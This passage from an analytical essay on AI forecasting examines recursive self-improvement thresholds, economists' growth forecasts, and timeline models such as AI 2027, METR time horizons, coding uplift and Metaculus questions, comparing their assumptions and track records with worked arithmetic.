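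The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also describes staff, and labour is only one part of research. An accurate figure would probably make the feedback look weaker.

The first factor could also be too low. By one cited estimate, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when all stages of training are included. The table shows how the product changes if research effort still triples each year.

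| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | If AI has doubled research productivity | If AI has quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times a year | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration in three of the four cases, but combining the two higher estimates takes it past the threshold. The conclusion that AI hasn't yet reached that threshold is therefore reasonable but not secure. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper adds that the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

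The paper's second method expresses the 15% condition as a minimum share of research spending that goes on running AI models. Using the paper's estimates of how far better models can substitute for more computing power, that share would have to be at least half. Data on this share could help test the condition, but laboratories don't publish the figure. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, but not what the share was at the start.

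Bottlenecks could still end an acceleration. Suppose a training process has two necessary parts that cost the same. If AI cuts the cost of one part to zero and leaves the other unchanged, the process becomes only twice as efficient, just as unlimited productivity in half of the economy's tasks only doubled output. Some improvements also have natural limits. Software that uses half of a chip's capacity can't get more than twice as fast on the same chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such partial gains to produce "growth spurts".

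AI progress could also accelerate only on tasks where results are easy to check, such as programming, mathematics and making training more efficient. AI would then improve quickly at AI research but more slowly in messier parts of the economy. Benchmark scores on the easily checked tasks would rise sharply, but GDP might barely change.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models feedback against rising research difficulty. It finds that the point where feedback becomes strong enough to outweigh the difficulty need not come at any particular level of capability, so a benchmark score would not mark it. An AI company could pass this point before its progress visibly speeds up, or could progress rapidly without ever passing it. If companies learn from each other's improvements, the industry as a whole could pass the point even though no single company does.

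### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people in AI companies and policy, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked respondents to forecast economic growth at specified levels of AI capability, which separates disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about how a given capability would affect the economy.

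They described three possible states of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, completes years of research in months or days, and can control robots in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but the scenarios don't specify whether firms adopt AI.

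| Outcome | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, without assuming a scenario | 2.5% (median in every group) |
| Annual GDP growth by 2050, rapid scenario | 3.5% (economists), about 4% (experts overall) |
| Labour force participation by 2050, rapid scenario | 55%, compared with 62% now |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households by 2050, rapid scenario | 80% (economists) |

The experts attribute about half of the fall in participation, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. These changes are large but not unprecedented, since US growth was comparable after the Second World War.

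Economists expect far less growth than the explosive models predict, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks. At the economists' 3.5% a year, output doubles in 20 years, while at the explosive models' 30% it would grow 190-fold. After 20 years of 3.5% growth, the economy is only about 21% larger than it would be at 2.5%. In the simple model with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited productivity in 18% of tasks would produce a gain of that size without anyone changing jobs. Economists who accept the rapid scenario must therefore expect slow adoption, very strong bottlenecks or both.

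The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. Economists' forecasts were close together when they didn't have to assume a scenario, but varied widely in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about AI's effects rather than about its pace.

An invented example shows why this can happen. Two forecasters expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress and 4% with it, but one thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6%. Another two also expect 2% growth without rapid progress and agree that it has a 20% chance, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other 10%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.6%, much further apart than the first pair's, even though they agree on how likely rapid progress is.

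Karger and colleagues contrast their result with a view they attribute to Cunningham, that disagreement about AI's economic effects is mainly about how fast its capabilities will improve. A survey with only 69 economists can't settle this for the profession, or for forecasters in general. But in the rapid scenario, AI already outperforms every freelance programmer, so a higher score on a coding benchmark wouldn't change what these economists expect to follow from that scenario.

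The most important assumption is how far AI can replace people in the tasks that would otherwise limit output, including research. If AI still can't do some important tasks, spending will shift towards them and the wages of the people who do them will rise. If AI can do nearly all of them, firms can keep expanding by adding chips, and a growing share of income will go to whoever owns the chips. Wages and prices could show which is happening even while GDP growth still looks normal.

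## How forecasters turn thresholds into dates

Karger and colleagues asked economists what would follow if AI reached a given level by 2030. Other forecasters try to work out when it will get there. They usually pick a proxy that they can measure, such as the time horizon, and fit a trend to its past values. Then they decide which value of the proxy would stand for the capability they care about, and add time for whatever the proxy misses. If the proxy doubles at a steady rate, the wait is

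*T* = *d* × log₂(*L* / *N*) + *g*

where *N* is the proxy's current value, *L* is the required level, *d* is the doubling time and *g* is the extra time. Suppose a forecaster thinks the proxy must rise about a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings. With a doubling time of six months and an extra year for the rest, the wait is six years. A doubling time of four months would shorten it by 20 months, and a required level four times as high would lengthen it by a year. Measurements can supply *N* and, less reliably, *d*. The other two values are mostly judgement.

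### Computing power and school ages

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used computing power as the proxy in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a primary school pupil and GPT-4 to a bright high school student. He estimated that "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, had grown roughly 100,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected similar growth in the four years after GPT-4, plus gains from better tools and more time to reason. He argued that a second jump of that size could plausibly produce an automated AI researcher by 2027.

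Narayanan and Kapoor objected to extrapolations of this kind in *AI scaling myths*, published the same month, on the grounds that scaling laws predict how well a larger model will guess the next word, but not which new abilities it will have. School ages are also a poor unit for measuring a model's ability, because GPT-4 did better on many exams than most high school students but couldn't learn to do a summer job. The trend also doesn't show how much more effective compute a model needs to get from a student's level to a researcher's. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the gap is eight factors of ten instead of five, the forecast date is three years later.

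In *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe forecasts that used this approach before Aschenbrenner's essay. In 1988 Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted AGI in 2010, but in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computing power needed to train something like a human brain and gave a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson's model originally gave 2040. With newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms improved faster than he had assumed. Kokotajlo and colleagues think these forecasts have a surprisingly good record, but that judgment is early, since AGI as they define it hasn't arrived.

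### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. None of its authors considered 2027 the median year. The scenario's dates rest on a forecast of when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define this as a system that would let an AI company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

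Lifland and Jurkovic's preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a human baseline. They counted 1.5 as saturation, which they took to be about the average for the best human. The S-shaped curve they fitted to the record scores reaches 1.5 in 2026.

The forecasters then listed what a system with that score would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, closing each gap would take. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

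| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
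| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide because medians of skewed estimates don't add up exactly. Adding 42.5 months to mid-2026 gives the start of 2030. Lifland's model gave an earlier date, 2028, partly because of the assumption that AI would speed up the research along the way. Jurkovic's gave 2027 and FutureSearch's gave 2032. Lifland and Jurkovic had data for the first gap and for cost and speed, but say they estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. The forecasters disagree most about work without supplied tests, where FutureSearch's figure is six times Jurkovic's.

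FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* calls the method clever but, after allowing for factors outside the model, gives a final median of November 2033. *Comments on AI 2027* is more critical of the method. It argues that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A reply on the same page accepts that this pattern exists but says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal. The "anything else" row allows for such surprises, but Lifland's 5.5 months is a small allowance if the pattern holds.

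### A curve that reaches infinity

The other, simpler method in *Timelines Forecast* extrapolates METR's time horizon. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and Lifland thought it needed ten years. They gave probabilities of 40% and 45% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

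The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what that assumption implies. The doubling times form a geometric series, so *n* doublings take

*T* = (*d* / 0.1) × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total never exceeds ten times the first doubling time, or 45 months, however large *n* is. The table applies both growth patterns to the two thresholds and to an absurd one. It leaves out the model's other adjustments and uses a 2,000-hour working year.

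| Required horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 trillion years | 238 months | Just under 45 months |

Lifland's much higher threshold delays the forecast date by more than two years with steady doubling, but by only eight months with the accelerating curve. Choosing the accelerating curve therefore obscures most of the disagreement about what a superhuman coder must be able to do. titotal also objected that the forecasters had picked the 10% figure without evidence and treated it as certain.

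The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) rejects most of the criticism but acknowledges a few mistakes. The case for some acceleration is reasonable, because if AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon must eventually become infinite. But that argument doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how sharp it is. Lifland's May 2025 update of the model moved his median from 2027 to 2029 with the time-horizon method and from 2028 to 2030 with the other method.

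### Three years or one

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model. It still extrapolates the time horizon, but it also simulates the supply of chips and researchers and the effect of AI on research. The new target is an "automated coder", which can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The forecast date for full automation of coding is three to five years later than in the old model. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their changes to the model, especially a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, altered their views more than new evidence did.

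Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

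Cutting the threshold from three years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, doublings. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by 6.3 months. Forecasters can calculate the date itself by assuming that Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of one hour in February 2026 and that steady doubling continues.

| Doubling time | Required horizon | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
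| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.6 | November 2031 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 11.0 | February 2031 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.6 | April 2030 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 11.0 | October 2029 |

The shorter doubling time matters about three times as much as the lower threshold. All four dates are later than Kokotajlo's mid-2028 because his model lets doublings speed up.

That acceleration also makes the full model less sensitive to the threshold. In a comment on the AI Futures Project update, Lifland replaced Kokotajlo's values with his own one at a time. Raising the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moved the date from June to October 2028. Raising the required horizon from 1 year to 125 years then moved it to December 2029, a delay of 14 months, compared with 31 months under steady doubling. So cutting the required horizon from three years to one probably moved Kokotajlo's published date by less than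 the 6.3 months that steady doubling would imply.

Two forecasters who work together can disagree by a factor of 125 because nobody has observed the threshold. Lifland thinks Kokotajlo accepts lower reliability and counts the length of team projects differently. The type of task also matters. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on programming tasks that are easy to check, but gives slightly less than a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If so, a model could pass Kokotajlo's number on one kind of task and still be far from replacing the staff.

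The Redwood forecasts have also moved in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of full automation by about the start of 2029 from 25% at the beginning of 2025 to 15% after GPT-5. The estimate then nearly doubled in 2026.

### Coding speed and revenue as proxies

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including doubt about whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other proxies and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1.

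Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and a required uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one of these estimates at a time and counts from August 2026.

| Change | Date reached |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2, the top of a range based on METR's trial | May 2029 |
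| Uplift is now 4, as Anthropic's staff report | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The main attraction of this method is that the required level matters much less than it does with time horizons. The uncertainty lies instead in the present value, which a company could at least measure.

The estimated trend relies on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Part of that rise may come from differences between the surveys, because the first figure is a median for heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from another survey. Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration would matter only if it had grown, which is right if staff always overstate the uplift by the same proportion. Kokotajlo's figure of five months is more cautious than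 the 3.5 months that the surveys imply when adjusted for an unusually strong model.

One reader objected that a company may still need its programmers even if AI makes them faster. The AI Futures Project replied that AI is gradually taking over coding work, so the speedup indicates how close AI is to doing all of it. This is plausible for writing code, but less so for deciding what to build, which people could keep doing while AI speeds up the rest of the work.

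The other new proxy is revenue. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which they estimate is rising by 15 points a year. Nobody knows how much revenue an automated coder would bring in, but if it were ten times today's level, the trend would reach it in one year, or in two years if it were a hundred times. Lifland and colleagues expect revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year, and at sixfold a tenfold rise would take about 15 months. Readers pointed out that a company can sell more without getting closer to AI that works alone, and that competition can hold revenue down as models improve.

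All three proxies gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than agreement among three separate studies would be, because the same people chose the inputs and all three methods feed into one model of AI progress. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift values.

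According to figures that a reader copied from the project's website, Kokotajlo's uplift version had a median of October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. The forecasters then adjust these results using their own judgement. Brendan Halstead, for instance, lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. By 24 November 2026 the AI Futures Project had not published another timelines update.

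### Different questions, different decades

Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. A single system has to pass four tests: a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a test on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028. Metaculus's harder AGI question also requires a longer Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model car. Its median was October 2032 in July. In early September it was February 2033, according to a reader of the AI Futures Project.

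The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel when AI will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert says 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) says 2047. These dates assume that such AI (AGI) arrives before 2100, which the panel considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median would be later, at the date when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%.

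A person could believe both the August 2028 and the 2050 forecasts, because they are for different thresholds. Suppose there are 500 occupations, and AI meets the institute's standard in half of them at the start of 2028 and in half of the remaining ones every 2.5 years after that. It reaches 90% of occupations in late 2033, 99% in early 2042 and the last one around 2048. AI could pass all four Metaculus tests in 2028 without changing these dates. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as top experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, which a reader complained is useless until somebody defines "virtually". In this example, that definition could be met at any date in the second half of the range.

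Forecasts also differ in what they assume about politics. Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have assumed in their forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus forecasters have to allow for pauses and regulation, so a later date from them doesn't necessarily mean they expect less of the technology.

In a 2023 survey of AI academics that Kokotajlo and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify, and many respondents probably hadn't compared the two questions.

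### How earlier forecasts turned out

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025. They had signed up mostly through an AI newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
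| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

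Two benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Among the measures of AI progress, forecasts missed revenue by the largest proportion. The starting revenue figure was out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that correcting it would have raised a typical forecast to $19 billion at most. People who expected AGI late did about as well as those who expected it early.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and they counted the best actual score as 74.5%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the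 same forecast remarkably close because it counted a later score, the 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached by late September.

Their grade for the 80% time horizon depends on which prediction they use. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the original model that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on their published graph, which contained an error. By August 2026 they put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

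Forecasts made in early 2026 often proved too slow. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) says that its author's mid-January prediction of the year's longest 50% time horizon was clearly too conservative by early March. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The revenue results contradict a popular summary of this record, which is that AI gets more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. If that were right, forecasters who expect rapid progress would be right about scores and too high about effects, but even this unusually optimistic group guessed about half the true revenue. Public concern fits the summary, but it measures opinion, not usefulness. AI's overall speed-up of AI software research also fits the summary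 because it ran behind AI 2027's schedule, but that was mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of where it started.

The evidence is too thin to show that forecasters err in opposite directions on benchmark scores and economic effects. The 2025 survey had five questions about benchmarks and only one about money, its respondents shared a similar outlook, and a single wave of strong models can make several benchmark forecasts wrong at once. Revenue is also a poor measure of productivity, since some firms buy AI without reporting any gain. Forecasts of growth and employment would test the pattern properly, but most of them run to 2030 or 2050.
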